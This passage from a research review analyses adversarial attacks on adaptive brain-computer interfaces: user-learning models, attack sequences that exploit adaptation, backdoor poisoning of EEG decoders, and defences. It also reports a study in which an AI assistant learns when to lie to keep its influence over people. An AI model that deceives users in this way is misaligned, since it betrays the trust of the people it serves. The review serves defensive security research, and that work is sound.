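The distinction matters for attack simulations because an attack creates conditions that the original experiment did not include. A model of the joint system may work well for decoder settings similar to those tested and still fail under attack if its learning rule for the user is wrong.

### Separating the user from the loop

Waggoner suggests adding random probes, running longer experiments without frequent decoder restarts, and fitting models in which the user has a hidden internal state. With a few additions, these suggestions make a workable procedure.

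The probes must be independent of everything the user does. Suppose the computer adds a small random velocity $p_t$ to the cursor, and the user responds to the cursor's displacement $x_t$ with $u_t=-kx_t+\xi_t$, where $\xi_t$ includes the wandering pull. Since the computer chose the probe without using the user's signals, the probe has no systematic relation to $\xi_t$. The experimenter can therefore estimate the gain from the parts of $u_t$ and $x_t$ that follow an earlier probe:

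$$k=-\frac{\operatorname{cov}(u_t,\,p_{t-h})}{\operatorname{cov}(x_t,\,p_{t-h})}$$

Here $h$ is a short lag, and $x_t$ should be the displacement that the user could see or predict at that moment. For the user with the wandering pull, this formula gives 6, where ordinary regression gave about 0. The experimenter can't use it to detect an effort limit without also comparing probes of different sizes. Waggoner's version randomly changes the decoder's weights. Adding a velocity instead is easier to analyse, because the velocity's size doesn't depend on how strongly the user is signalling.

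To measure learning, the experimenter can push each movement left or right at random and measure how much of the push the user compensates for on the next movement. If errors already vary by about 5 mm from movement to movement, estimating the learning rate with a standard error of 0.05 would require about 2,500 movements with 2 mm pushes, or about 400 with 5 mm pushes. At four seconds per movement, the smaller pushes would take nearly three hours and the larger ones 27 minutes, so pushes small enough not to bother the user may take too long to be practical.

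Some blocks should use a fixed decoder, so that any remaining change comes from the user or from drift in the signals. Willett and colleagues did this by calibrating the decoder at the start of each session and then keeping it fixed. Repeating the opening conditions at the end of the session helps reveal drift. A fixed decoder doesn't rule out Waggoner's second user, though, because the changes in that user's encoder can cancel whether or not the decoder changes.

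Other blocks should hide the cursor while the software keeps recording where it would have gone. Users can't correct an error they don't see, so movements in these blocks show what they have learned to do in advance. They also separate forgetting from relearning. With the earlier values of $a=0.98$ and $b=0.2$, a user would keep 67 per cent of their compensation after 20 movements with the cursor hidden, but less than 1 per cent after 20 with it visible. Muscle-interface users can still feel their arms, so hiding the cursor removes only part of their feedback.

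The experimenter should next fit several models to the same data, including a user who never learns, a user with an effort limit, and users who learn at one speed or two. Each model should be tested on entire patterns of perturbation that were left out of the fit, because neighbouring movements are so similar that withholding random movements would make the test too easy. The comparison should also include a replayed recording, which doesn't respond to the perturbation, since a user model that predicts no better than the recording adds nothing. Repeating one perturbation with the same person shows how much of the remaining error is ordinary variability that no model could predict.

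Good records help establish what was fixed and when. *Dendrite* (Kroflic and Babič, 2026) describes open-source software that stores each decoder with the settings and recordings that produced it. The software can also replay a recording through the same code that handles live signals.

### Two learners that fit the same data

Two models of a user facing a constant push of 10 mm predict errors that never differ by more than 0.4 mm over 30 movements. One is the one-state learner with $a=0.94$ and $b=0.2$. The other has a fast part with $a_f=0.9$ and $b_f=0.15$, and a slow part with $a_s=0.998$ and $b_s=0.05$. If a real person's errors varied randomly by 2 mm from one movement to the next, a single run could not show which model was right.

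By the end of the run, the models predict total compensations of 7.7 and 8.1 mm. The 8.1 mm is from the two-speed learner, with 3.4 mm in the fast part and 4.7 mm in the slow part. The attacker now reverses the push for three movements and then stops, and the experimenter hides the cursor. Positive numbers in the table mean that the user is still compensating for the original push.

| Stage | One-state learner | Fast-and-slow learner |
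|---|---|---|
| After 30 movements with the original push | 7.7 mm | 8.1 mm |
| After three movements with the reversed push | −1.5 mm | −0.8 mm |
| After five hidden movements | −1.1 mm | 0.5 mm |
| After 10 hidden movements | −0.8 mm | 1.3 mm |
| After 30 hidden movements | −0.2 mm | 2.2 mm |

After the reversal, the two-speed learner has a fast part of −3.3 mm and a slow part of 2.5 mm, which nearly cancel. The fast part then fades and leaves the slow one, so the old compensation returns without any further perturbation. The one-state learner doesn't show this return because its single state only decays.

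The models predict average compensations of 1.4 mm and −0.7 mm over the 30 hidden movements. With 2 mm of random variation, the average of 30 measurements has a standard error of about 0.4 mm, so one run would probably be enough to distinguish the models.

The reversed movements are much less informative, since the two predictions differ by only about half a millimetre. This is because two linear models that start with no compensation and respond identically to an endless constant push must respond identically to every other push. Different models can fit the constant push equally well only because the recording is noisy and short. Hiding the cursor makes the difference easier to see, because the user no longer corrects the returning compensation. If the cursor stayed visible, the two-speed learner's rebound would peak at only about 0.8 mm.

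Evaluators who tested only the constant push would have no reason to reject the one-state model. They might then conclude that a short reversal had almost cleared the user's compensation, when much of it was about to return. Searching for the most harmful attack makes this problem worse, because the search tends to pick sequences on which the model is wrong. Evaluators therefore need to test reversals on people before relying on a simulator to predict how users respond to them.

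### From simulated users to muscle signals

The easiest check uses only simulated users, whose rules the experimenter knows. The experimenter should run the full fitting procedure on data from a simulated user who does not learn, paired with a decoder that adapts. If the fitted model shows the user learning, the procedure is faulty. The check should also include users with effort limits, drifting biases and two speeds of learning.

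Simulated users should also make the mistakes about the device that a person would make. Willett's simulated user has a forward model that always matches the decoder exactly. When the decoder's speed or smoothing changes, the simulator searches for the amount of braking that gives the shortest average movement time and assumes that the user adopts it at once. Wilson and colleagues use a variant in which the user sees the cursor 200 milliseconds late but knows the true speed and smoothing settings. These assumptions are reasonable for a practised user, but they mean that a simulated victim has the correct new settings as soon as an attack changes them. If an attacker doubled the cursor's speed from 50 to 100 mm/s, a person expecting the old speed would misjudge its position by 10 mm after a 200-millisecond delay, while the simulated user would make no error. An attack simulator should start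 with the old settings in the user's forward model and let the user learn the new ones.

Willett's model is still among the best-tested simulators, because Willett and colleagues compared it with held-out data from people with implants. It predicted the effects of changing cursor speed and smoothing and, in nine further datasets, the effects of target size and distance. Its average predictions showed little bias, but in one session it overestimated how fast and straight the cursor would move at the lowest smoothing setting. A model fitted to one participant's slow-cursor blocks did not always predict fast-cursor blocks well, and the team thinks this was because the slow blocks contained too few corrections near the target. For attacks, this suggests fitting the model to data that include large errors and the user's attempts to correct them.

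The next stage puts a person in control of simulated neural signals. In *Validation of a non-invasive, real-time, human-in-the-loop model...* (Awasthi, Lin and colleagues, 2022), 25 healthy people wore a glove with 19 sensors. A neural network trained on recordings from two monkeys turned the participants' finger movements into artificial firing rates, and a standard decoder turned those into cursor velocity every 25 milliseconds. Over four visits, the participants' error rates, the straightness of their cursor paths and their rate of improvement were similar to those in three earlier studies of people with implants.

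Implant users in two of the three earlier studies, however, changed direction about 2.5 times as often as the glove users. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the extra classifier those studies used to select targets may explain this. The artificial signals were also simpler than the monkeys' own. The two main patterns of activity accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in the artificial signals, against 36 per cent in the recordings. A simulator with simpler signals could give misleading results about attacks that force users to produce unusual patterns of neural activity. Because implant studies include so few people, "similar" here means that the results fall in the same range, which is weaker evidence than showing that the two groups respond alike to a given change.

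*Closed-loop motor imagery EEG simulation for brain-computer interfaces* (Shin, Suma and He, 2022) compared simulated and live control more directly. Ten people moved a cursor left or right, once with live EEG and once with a computer mouse whose movements generated artificial EEG. The team tested ten values of three decoder and task settings in both versions. The two versions led to similar statistical conclusions 55 per cent of the time, and in both, people did better when the cursor could move faster.

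Agreement about which setting works better doesn't mean that people learn in the same way. The simulator fixes the relation between mouse movement and EEG, so participants can change how they move the mouse but can't learn to produce different brain activity. Shin and colleagues point out as an advantage that the software records the person's intended movement at every moment. Researchers could use this record to check whether a decoder's estimates of intention remain accurate during an attack.

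The next stage uses muscle-signal interfaces, which replace the artificial signals with ones that people produce themselves. These interfaces are well suited to running the probes, hidden-cursor blocks and reversals on enough people to see individual differences. *Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* shows why this stage is worthwhile. Federated learning trains a shared decoder by exchanging model updates instead of raw recordings. In offline simulations it appeared to improve both performance and privacy, but with live users it kept a privacy advantage and had performance problems that the simulations had not predicted. Live adaptation may not be the only cause, because the live participants trained the decoder one at a time, which standard federated methods are not designed for.

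### Tests with people who use brain interfaces

Only tests with brain-interface users can show whether the model holds for cortical signals and for people who can't feel the movement they attempt. They should come last, with the model's parameters and predictions fixed in advance, and should cover only questions that the earlier stages can't answer.

Participants in Willett's study gave informed consent in a clinical trial approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and several ethics boards. Researchers shouldn't assume that consent to ordinary cursor research covers deliberate interference. Participants need to know that some blocks will contain perturbations, what these might feel like, and that they can refuse without losing access to their device. Researchers can withhold the exact timing, since advance warning would change how people respond, but should disclose it afterwards.

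A cautious protocol would also include these safeguards:

- The participant can stop the test without using the interface under test. For someone who can't speak or press a button, this could be an agreed eye movement, with a carer watching for it.
- The cursor controls only a practice task. It can't send messages, move a wheelchair or robotic arm, or change electrical stimulation.
- Perturbations start small and increase only if the previous size produced the predicted response.
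- The software saves the decoder beforehand and keeps data from perturbed blocks out of later recalibration.
- The team sets stopping rules before the session, for instance three missed targets in a row, any report of distress, or an after-effect that lasts longer than predicted.

Restoring the saved decoder undoes the change to the device, but the user may still have an after-effect. After 30 movements with the 10 mm push, the one-state learner needs seven normal movements with a visible cursor to bring its after-effect below 1 mm, while the two-speed learner needs 14. The session should allow for the slower learner and continue until the participant's measured errors return to their starting level. A short check the next day, before the participant relies on the interface again, could catch any compensation that has returned overnight.

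## Testing attacks against the simulated loop

Evaluators can use a user model that has passed these checks to test thousands of adversarial perturbations that nobody should try on a patient. They first have to decide what the simulated attacker can alter, by how much, and what counts as harm.

### Where the attacker gets in

In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) describe the working cycle of a brain-computer interface as a sequence of steps, each a possible point of attack, from the hardware to the user's own thinking. They warn that attacks on several points at once may be stronger or harder to detect. A simulation of the loop can begin with three entry points: the signal, what the user sees or hears, and the recalibration data. Perturbations of the same size can have very different effects at each point.

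The learner from the earlier examples has a retention factor of $a=0.98$ and a learning rate of $b=0.2$. If an attacker perturbs the signal so that the cursor lands 10 mm to the right, the user sees the error and learns to remove most of it. An attacker could instead leave the signal alone and display the cursor 10 mm to the right of its true position, while the software still uses the true position to decide what the user has selected. At first only the display is wrong. As the user learns to bring the displayed cursor onto the target, the true cursor moves left and ends up 9.09 mm off target, while the displayed error falls to 0.91 mm. Learning causes the harm in this second attack, so a simulation must score the device's true position as well as what the user sees.

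*Adversarial Stimuli* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2022) tested an attack that altered what live users saw. Seven people played the video game Pong through an EEG headset, imagining throwing a ball to move the paddle up and kicking one to move it down. In the attacked version, the paddle and ball flickered at random intervals. The average score fell from 17.1 to 8.0, and all seven did worse.

The halved score makes the effect look larger than it was, because a game ended after the sixth missed ball or after three minutes. If every game ended through misses, the scores correspond to hitting roughly 74 per cent of balls without the flicker and 57 per cent with it. Upadhayay and Behzadan also conclude that the flicker did more harm in the game than in a less stressful warm-up exercise, but this rests on a calculation error. They define the error rate as the points lost divided by a person's normal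 score, but they divided the warm-up losses by 12, the maximum score. With the right divisor, scores fell by 41 per cent in the warm-up and 51 per cent in the game, and the difference narrowly misses statistical significance in a paired test on the seven people.

The experiment is still useful evidence that an attacker can harm control without touching the neural signals or the decoder. It probably doesn't show the worst that visual interference could do, since the flicker was random and nobody searched for a more harmful pattern. It also doesn't show whether people would get used to the flicker, because each game lasted at most three minutes.

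The evidence on training-data attacks comes from recordings. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, added a small share of altered and deliberately mislabelled recordings to the data used to train EEG decoders. The decoders learned to associate the alteration with the attacker's chosen output. One network, trained to recognise the brain's response to an error, classified about 65.5 per cent of normal recordings correctly with or without the poisoning, so testing it only on normal recordings would not have revealed the attack. When test recordings contained the alteration, the share assigned to the attacker's class rose from 5 to 77 per cent. The attack was less reliable against an older type of decoder for imagined movement, where it succeeded at most 38 per cent of the time.

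These decoders learned once, from a fixed set of recordings, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user's responses become the next batch of training data. The loop can enlarge a small error in recalibration data, as in the earlier simulation, where misplacing the target by 1 mm led to a false correction of 11 mm. An attacker who can shift recalibration data by up to 1 mm may therefore do more lasting harm than one who can shift the cursor by the same amount, so evaluators should report results for each entry point separately.

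### Harms measured over time

A static attack test usually gives one number, such as accuracy under attack. Five measures cover most of what can happen to a user over time:

- Peak error is the largest error in any movement. It matters most when a single large mistake could injure someone.
- Average error describes the whole period of the attack. The examples below use the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors.
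- The after-effect is the error in the first movement after the attack stops.
- Time to recover is the number of movements after the attack before the error falls below a chosen limit and stays there.
- Abandonment records whether the user stops using the device, and when.

Evaluators should compare each measure with a run of the same simulated user without an attack, because users miss some targets even then. Average error alone can understate the harm when a user gives up. If one user quits after three movements and another continues for 300, their average errors may be the same, though the first has lost nearly all use of the device. The simulation should therefore also count the movements that the user would have made had they not quit.

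No experiment gives a reliable rule for when people quit using neural interfaces. *Position* (2025), a paper about people who make decisions with the help of AI, argues that attack tests usually assume a decision-maker who never changes, and that even small visible drops in an AI's accuracy quickly erode trust. People can ignore an AI adviser they distrust and decide alone, but someone who depends on a speller to communicate may keep using it after losing trust. It therefore makes sense to run each attack with several quitting rules, including one in which the user never quits.

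### Choosing a whole sequence

An adaptation-aware attacker has to choose all the perturbations together, because each one changes how the user and the decoder will respond to the next. Let $p_n$ be the perturbation in movement $n$, $x_n$ the user's compensation and $d_n$ the decoder's correction. An attack lasting $T$ movements is the solution to

$$\max_{p_0,\dots,p_{T-1}}\;H(e_0,e_1,\dots,e_{T+R-1})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |p_n|\le B$$

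where the errors come from the earlier model of two learners, except that the perturbation can now change with every movement:

$$e_n=p_n-x_n-d_n$$

Here $H$ is the chosen measure of harm and $B$ is the budget for each movement. After the attack, the simulation runs for $R$ more movements with $p_n=0$, so that after-effects count toward the harm. Other models of the two learners can replace this one. *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, for instance, describes how to simulate a user and an adaptive interface learning together without specifying the task or the user's intention.

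A static attack test is the special case in which $x_n$ and $d_n$ stay at zero. The error then equals the perturbation, and the order of the perturbations doesn't matter. Order doesn't matter for attacks on recordings either. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, searched for a single filter that would do the most damage on average across a set of recorded trials while hardly changing the signals. Reordering the trials would not change their score.

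When the user learns, the order of the attacker's pushes greatly affects the error. Suppose the decoder is fixed and the attacker has 100 pushes of 10 mm, 50 to the right and 50 to the left. The average error over the 100 movements is 3.7 mm if all the pushes to the right come first, and 11.1 mm if the pushes alternate.

If the learner is linear and harm is measured by peak or average error, at least one of the most harmful attacks uses the whole budget in every movement. The evaluator therefore only has to choose left or right for each movement, and a computer can check all of the roughly one million sequences for 20 movements. This shortcut fails for users who may quit, because an attacker might do more harm by starting with small perturbations.

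An attacker who can watch the device may adjust each perturbation to what has happened so far, rather than fix the sequence in advance. Tu, Rampazzi and Hei (2022) did this with sensor-driven machines in *Towards Adversarial Control Loops in Sensor Attacks*. Watching gives no advantage in a simulation without noise if the attacker already has the right user model, but it could help a lot with a real person, whose behavior varies.

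### How large the error can get

With a fixed decoder and a budget of 10 mm, a static test gives an error of 10 mm for every full-sized push. Under a constant push, the learner's actual error settles at 0.91 mm, but by then the user has built up 9.09 mm of compensation. If the attacker suddenly pushes the other way, the reversed push and the compensation point in the same direction, and the error is

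$$-10-9.09=-19.09\text{ mm}$$

The attacker never exceeded the budget. Most of the preparation was quick, since a reversal after ten movements already gave an error of 18.3 mm.

To see whether any other sequence could do worse, write the current error in terms of all the perturbations so far:

$$e_n=p_n-b\sum_{j\ge1}(a-b)^{\,j-1}p_{n-j}$$

With the numbers in the example, this is

$$e_n=p_n-0.2\,p_{n-1}-0.156\,p_{n-2}-0.122\,p_{n-3}-\cdots$$

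Every earlier perturbation enters with a minus sign, because the user has learned to oppose it. The error is therefore largest when all the earlier pushes went one way and the current one goes the other. Adding up the sizes of the coefficients gives the limit on the peak error:

$$|e_n|\le B\left(1+\frac{b}{1-a+b}\right)=1.909\,B$$

The reversal after full adaptation reaches this limit, so no attack on this learner can produce a larger peak. If $a$ is below 1 and $b$ is no larger than $a$, the limit is less than twice the budget, however fast the user learns.

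A reversal raises the error only briefly, so an attacker who wants a high average needs a different sequence. The user cancels slow changes well and fast ones badly, and the fastest possible change is a push that switches direction in every movement. The user then always compensates for the previous push, which makes the current one worse. If the size of this misdirected compensation settles at $X$, the learning rule requires

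$$X=bB-(a-b)X,\qquad\text{so}\qquad X=\frac{bB}{1+a-b}=1.12\text{ mm}$$

and the error in every movement approaches

$$B+X=\frac{1+a}{1+a-b}\,B=1.112\,B$$

Any long sequence of perturbations is a mixture of slower and faster cycles, and this learner amplifies none of them more than it amplifies the alternating push. The long-run root-mean-square error is therefore at most 1.112 times the root-mean-square perturbation.

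The static test overstates the long-run error from a constant push elevenfold, understates the peak error after a reversal by nearly half, and misses the 9.09 mm after-effect. Its estimate of the average error under an alternating push is only about 10 per cent too low, so a more elaborate test would add little there.

These limits depend on how the attacker's budget is defined. A cap on the push in each movement doesn't limit how long the attacker can prepare. If the budget instead caps the sum of the squared pushes at that of a single 10 mm push, the best possible sequence produces a peak of only 10.5 mm. An attacker who can act for weeks needs a different budget from one who has a few seconds, even if no single push exceeds 10 mm in either case.

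A decoder that adapts raises the limits slightly. With the earlier decoder learning rate of $c=0.05$, the user and the decoder together eventually cancel a constant push completely, so reversing the push produces an error of up to 20 mm. If the reversal came after 20 movements, the error would already be 19.4 mm. An alternating push produces errors of about 11.4 mm. The decoder's adaptation nearly eliminates the error from a steady push, but increases the error when the push changes direction.

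### Four attackers with the same budget

The model now also includes correction within a movement. The simulated user removes 80 per cent of any error that appears early in a movement, but has no time to correct one that appears just before the end. In both cases the user learns from the full error, and the learned compensation comes at the same point in the movement as the attacker's push. Four attackers can each push the cursor by up to 10 mm per movement.

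The random attacker pushes early and chooses the direction by coin toss. The static attacker plans its attack using a recording, where every full-sized push produces a 10 mm error whatever its timing or direction. It therefore has no reason to vary either, and pushes right early in each movement. An attacker that models correction pushes at the end of the movement and, because it expects no learning, also pushes right every time. An attacker that also models learning pushes late and chooses the directions to suit the intended harm.

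The table shows how far the cursor ends up from the target if the user never quits. Recovery is the number of movements after the attack in which the cursor still misses by at least 1 mm.

| Attacker | Peak error | Long-run average error | After-effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Below 3.8 mm | 2.1 mm | Typically 0.6 mm | Usually none |
| Static | 2.0 mm | 0.2 mm | 1.8 mm | 3 movements |
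| Models correction | 10.0 mm | 0.9 mm | 9.1 mm | 9 movements |
| Also models learning, seeks a high peak | 19.1 mm | 0.9 mm until the reversal | 5.1 mm | 7 movements |
| Also models learning, seeks a high average | 12.0 mm | 11.1 mm | 1.1 mm | 1 movement |

In the simulated loop, the random attacker causes a higher average error than the static one. The reverse happens on recordings, where Meng, Jiang and colleagues found that a randomly generated filter barely affected the decoders, while their optimised filter reduced accuracy almost to chance. Randomness helps the attacker in the loop because the user can't learn to expect the next push. Without a random attacker for comparison, evaluators could blame an attack's optimisation for harm that unpredictability alone would cause.

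Modelling learning also doesn't always help the attacker. The attacker who models only correction produces the largest after-effect possible within the budget, because a constant push builds up the most compensation. The high-peak attacker has to reverse the push for one movement, during which the user unlearns almost half of the compensation.

The results change if the user follows the earlier rule and quits after three consecutive errors above 5 mm. The attacker who models correction and the one who alternates the push then both make the user quit after three movements. Both succeed if the aim is to deprive the user of the device, but neither can then cause any other harm. An attacker who wants the 19 mm peak has to keep the user from quitting, and can do so by starting with a 5 mm push and reaching the full 10 mm on the seventh movement, which keeps every error before the reversal to 5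 mm or less. The static and random attackers never come near the quitting limit.

### What machines can do to people who adapt

A limited search found no study that optimised an attack against a person learning to use a neural interface. The closest experiments used a mouse or touchscreen.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, recruited 20 people online for each of three experiments. Each participant moved a cursor sideways, which set a number $h$, and tried to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The height of the bar also depended on a number $m$, which the machine chose and the participant could not see. The person and the machine had different costs:

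$$c_H=\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac{7}{30}m^2-\tfrac13hm+\tfrac{2}{15}h-\tfrac{22}{75}m+\tfrac{12}{125}$$

$$c_M=\tfrac12m^2+h^2-hm$$

The bar showed the person's cost, $c_H$. The best outcome for the person was $h=0.1$ and $m=0.7$, and the best for the machine was $h=0$ and $m=0$, so their objectives partly conflicted.

The first experiment compared seven speeds of machine adaptation. During each 40-second trial, the machine changed $m$ in steps that lowered its own cost. At the slowest setting, $m$ stayed at −0.2, and people settled near the Nash equilibrium of $h=m=-0.2$. At the fastest, the machine in effect copied the person's choice, and both settled near 0.2. According to the formulas, this shift lowers the person's cost from 0.144 to 0.080 and leaves the machine's unchanged. Fast adaptation helped people here, but Madduri's participants tracked the target less well with a fast decoder, so the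 speed at which a machine adapts doesn't determine who benefits.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to small changes in $m$, then chose the rule for setting $m$ that would be best if people kept responding that way. But people changed their responses too, and over ten rounds the outcome moved towards a point that was better for the people and worse for the machine. The shift was statistically significant only in the rules they followed, not in their actions. An attacker who plans around a user's current behaviour may end up worse off once the user adapts.

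The third experiment is the most relevant to attacks. The machine again followed a rule, $m=Lh$, but didn't estimate the person's behaviour or cost. In each pair of 20-second trials, it tested two slightly different values of $L$, then moved $L$ in the direction that lowered its own cost. After ten pairs, people's actions had shifted from near 0.2 towards zero, the machine's optimum. Its final costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible value.

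The participants had not stopped acting in their own interest. Once the machine commits to $m=Lh$, a person who moves $h$ also moves $m$, and the best available choice is the value of $h$ that minimises $c_H(h,Lh)$. At $L=1$ this is 0.2. For the person's best choice to be zero, the slope of the cost has to vanish there:

$$\left.\frac{d}{dh}\,c_H(h,Lh)\right|_{h=0}=\frac{2}{15}-\frac{22}{75}L=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L=\frac{5}{11}$$

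With this rule, a person who tries as hard as possible to shrink the bar does exactly what the machine is designed to make them do. The formulas also suggest that people might not notice, because their cost rises from 0.080 to 0.096 and the display showed its square root, so the bar would be only about 10 per cent taller.

This is strong evidence that a machine can steer people in a simple task without a model of what they want. The final values of $L$ still differed significantly from 5/11, so the machine had not learned the predicted rule exactly, but people's actions had shifted as the theory predicted. Chasnov and colleagues, who published the work in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025, also ran versions with other starting points, other machine optima and differently shaped cost functions.

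These experiments are much weaker evidence about neural interfaces. Participants set a single number by hand while a screen continuously showed the one quantity they were supposed to minimise. Someone with an implant has to weigh accuracy against effort and fatigue without seeing a combined cost on a screen, and the neural signals add noise. A machine would probably need many more trials to tell which of two rules worked better. Each experiment lasted only 10 to 14 minutes, so it can't show whether people retain the new behaviour or suffer after-effects. The experimenters also chose costs under which the machine's optimum did the person little harm, whereas an attacker might want outcomes that the person would resist much more strongly.

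Other work suggests that in tasks like these it isn't especially hard to estimate a person's costs, or to do without the estimate. The software in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* estimated how strongly each of ten people cared about position error in a tracking task, and the estimates levelled off within about 15 seconds. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) used a method like the one in the third experiment, but to help people. Its machine had no access to a person's cost, but it used people's responses to its rules to find the outcome that suited them best. It did so from all eight starting points in a test with 80 people, who also used a mouse and saw their cost on the screen.

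A simulated evaluation should include an attacker who starts without a user model and learns from the user's responses. Keeping the user's learning rate secret may slow such an attacker, but it won't necessarily prevent the attack. The simulation should count every trial the attacker needs, since the user experiences the failed attempts too.

### When the attacker has the wrong user model

The user model hasn't been tested in experiments on people under attack, so it could be wrong in ways that change which attack looks most dangerous. The next table gives the long-run average error for three sequences of 10 mm pushes, all of which come too late in the movement to be corrected. The first row uses the learner the attacker planned for, and the other rows use different users.

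| Actual user | Constant push | Alternating push | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns as the attacker assumed ($b=0.2$) | 0.9 mm | 11.1 mm | 10.5 mm |
| Learns faster ($b=0.5$) | 0.4 mm | 13.4 mm | 11.5 mm |
| Never learns | 10.0 mm | 10.0 mm | 10.0 mm |
| Recognises the alternation | 0.9 mm | 0.9 mm | 10.5 mm |

Misestimating the user's learning rate changes the size of the errors but not how the attacks rank. A faster learner suffers less from the constant push and more from the alternating one, because they adapt more closely to the last push. If the user never learns, all three attacks do equal harm, so the attacker gains nothing by modelling learning.

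The ranking of attacks changes for the last user, who notices that the pushes alternate and keeps a separate compensation for each direction, much as Ganguly and Carmena's monkey kept a separate skill for each of two decoders. If each compensation fades only while the user is using it, both behave like the response to a constant push, and the error settles at 0.9 mm. The alternating attack, which was the worst for the assumed learner, becomes one of the mildest, and the random attacker does more than ten times as much harm. A real person might fall between these two users, recognising the pattern after a while or only some of the time.

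The ranking of attacks can also depend on how error is measured. A user who recognises a regular alternation could still be surprised by a single reversal after a long constant push, and the peak error would again be about 19 mm. The reversal is therefore a more robust threat than the alternating push, at least when the concern is one large error.

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) used human subjects to test attackers that plan with different models, but did not use a neural interface. Twenty-five teams of three students answered trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the students decided how much weight to give to each teammate's answer and to the AI's. The assistant was right 75 per cent of the time for ten rounds, then began to choose when to lie. Each lie that the team discovered reduced the assistant's later influence, so it faced a trade-off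 over time like that of an attacker who wants to keep a user involved.

Musaffar and colleagues compared a simple psychological model, in which trust depends on counts of right and wrong answers, with a small neural network fitted to data from the experiment. The network predicted the students' decisions more accurately, and the team reports that the attack planned with it posed the greater risk. This fits the idea that an attacker gains from a better user model. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the user model, because the two attackers also pursued slightly different goals, and one planned to the end of the game while the other looked five rounds ahead.

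If evaluators plan and score an attack with the same user model, that attack will look as strong as it can, and another that would do more harm to real people may look weak. It is safer to plan attacks with each user model that fits the available data, then run every attack against every model. The comparison should include the random attacker, even though it is never the strongest against the learner that the attacker assumed. The average error under random attack stays between 10 and 11.5 mm for all four users in the table, so this estimate of harm depends very little on choosing the right user model.

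## Testing defences when the attacker anticipates adaptation

Most published defences for brain-machine interfaces protect decoders that don't change during use, and researchers test these defences on recorded EEG. Some work fairly well against sudden perturbations but offer much less protection against an attacker who shifts the signal slowly enough for the decoder to recalibrate to each small change.

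### Defences tested on recorded EEG

The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains the decoder on perturbed examples. In the notation of the static attack test, it looks for the decoder that solves

$$\min_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(D(u+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

For each training trial, the software finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget, then adjusts the decoder to reduce that damage. The expectation is an average over all training trials.

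Adversarial training can make a decoder less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024) proposes aligning the data first, so that recordings from different people or sessions have similar overall statistics. *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), a review from the same research group, reports that combining alignment with adversarial training improves both accuracy and robustness.

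Later results suggest that aligning the data doesn't always stop adversarial training from lowering accuracy on unperturbed signals. In *SAFE*, Jia, Chen and Wu (2026) used five EEG datasets to test decoders on people whose data was not used in training. They aligned the data for every method, but ordinary adversarial training still lowered this accuracy in four of the five datasets, by 1.3 to 9.6 percentage points.

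In addition to adversarial training, their own method perturbs the decoder's weights during training and rescales incoming signals using the average and spread of a batch of eight trials. The table shows balanced accuracy on six-class imagined movement, where guessing would give 16.7 per cent. All four versions were trained without pooling recordings from different people.

| Version | No attack | White-box attacks | Black-box attacks |
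|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 35.5% | 10.3% | 26.2% |
| Adversarial training only | 26.1% | 20.3% | 25.5% |
| Batch rescaling only | 42.3% | 12.9% | 40.9% |
| Full method | 41.9% | 27.8% | 41.3% |

The full method clearly helps, but a user who gets 28 per cent of commands right has little control. Almost all the benefit against black-box attacks comes from the rescaling, which is a simple form of decoder adaptation. Across eight of these four-second trials, or 32 seconds of signal, a perturbation in one trial can change how the software scales the other seven. Jia and colleagues report perturbed and unperturbed trials separately, so their scores don't show this effect.

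Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested whether compressing a decoder to run on a small device also protects it from attack. On four-class imagined movement, a standard network called EEGNet got 57.4 per cent of trials right without an attack and 22.8 per cent under projected gradient descent with a tiny perturbation (0.005 on a standardised scale). Removing half the network's weights, or storing them as 8-bit numbers, left both figures almost unchanged.

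Removing 70 per cent of the weights produced a decoder whose accuracy fell only from 26.0 to 24.0 per cent under attack, because it was already close to chance. A small drop in accuracy is therefore poor evidence of robustness unless the decoder also works well without an attack.

Rehman and Shafique also checked that their attack was strong enough. In a pilot test, 50 gradient steps did no more damage than 20. Perturbations computed on the full network worked almost as well on the 8-bit version, so the compression had not merely made the attacker's gradients useless.

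The results in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) show why such checks matter. Chowdhury and Hossain report that their network scored 88.2 per cent without an attack and 73.0 per cent under a one-step gradient attack, while three other networks fell below 7 per cent. But they also list scores of 99.9 to 100 per cent for their network at three attack strengths, higher than its score without an attack. They acknowledge that these results look unusually strong, and credit the input format and the averaging of ten networks. The attack may instead have revealed the correct label, because it uses that label to compute each perturbation, and a network trained on such examples can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. They describe projected gradient descent but give no results for it.

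Even a reliable static score has limited meaning once the decoder recalibrates. The budget $\varepsilon$ measures distance from a clean recording, but recalibration changes what counts as a normal signal. Suppose a decoder tolerates shifts of up to 1 mm. An attacker can shift the signal by 0.5 mm, wait for the decoder to recalibrate, and then add another 0.5 mm. After 20 rounds the signal has moved 10 mm, although each shift was within the decoder's tolerance. Recalibration might also erase the protection gained from adversarial training, unless every refit repeats that training.

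### Why natural drift gives an attacker cover

Engineers can't solve this problem by switching recalibration off, because natural drift would soon make the decoder inaccurate, as it did for T5. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* (Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2023) reports the same loss of accuracy in six monkeys over about 30 to 100 days, even though the animals' movements were generally stable.

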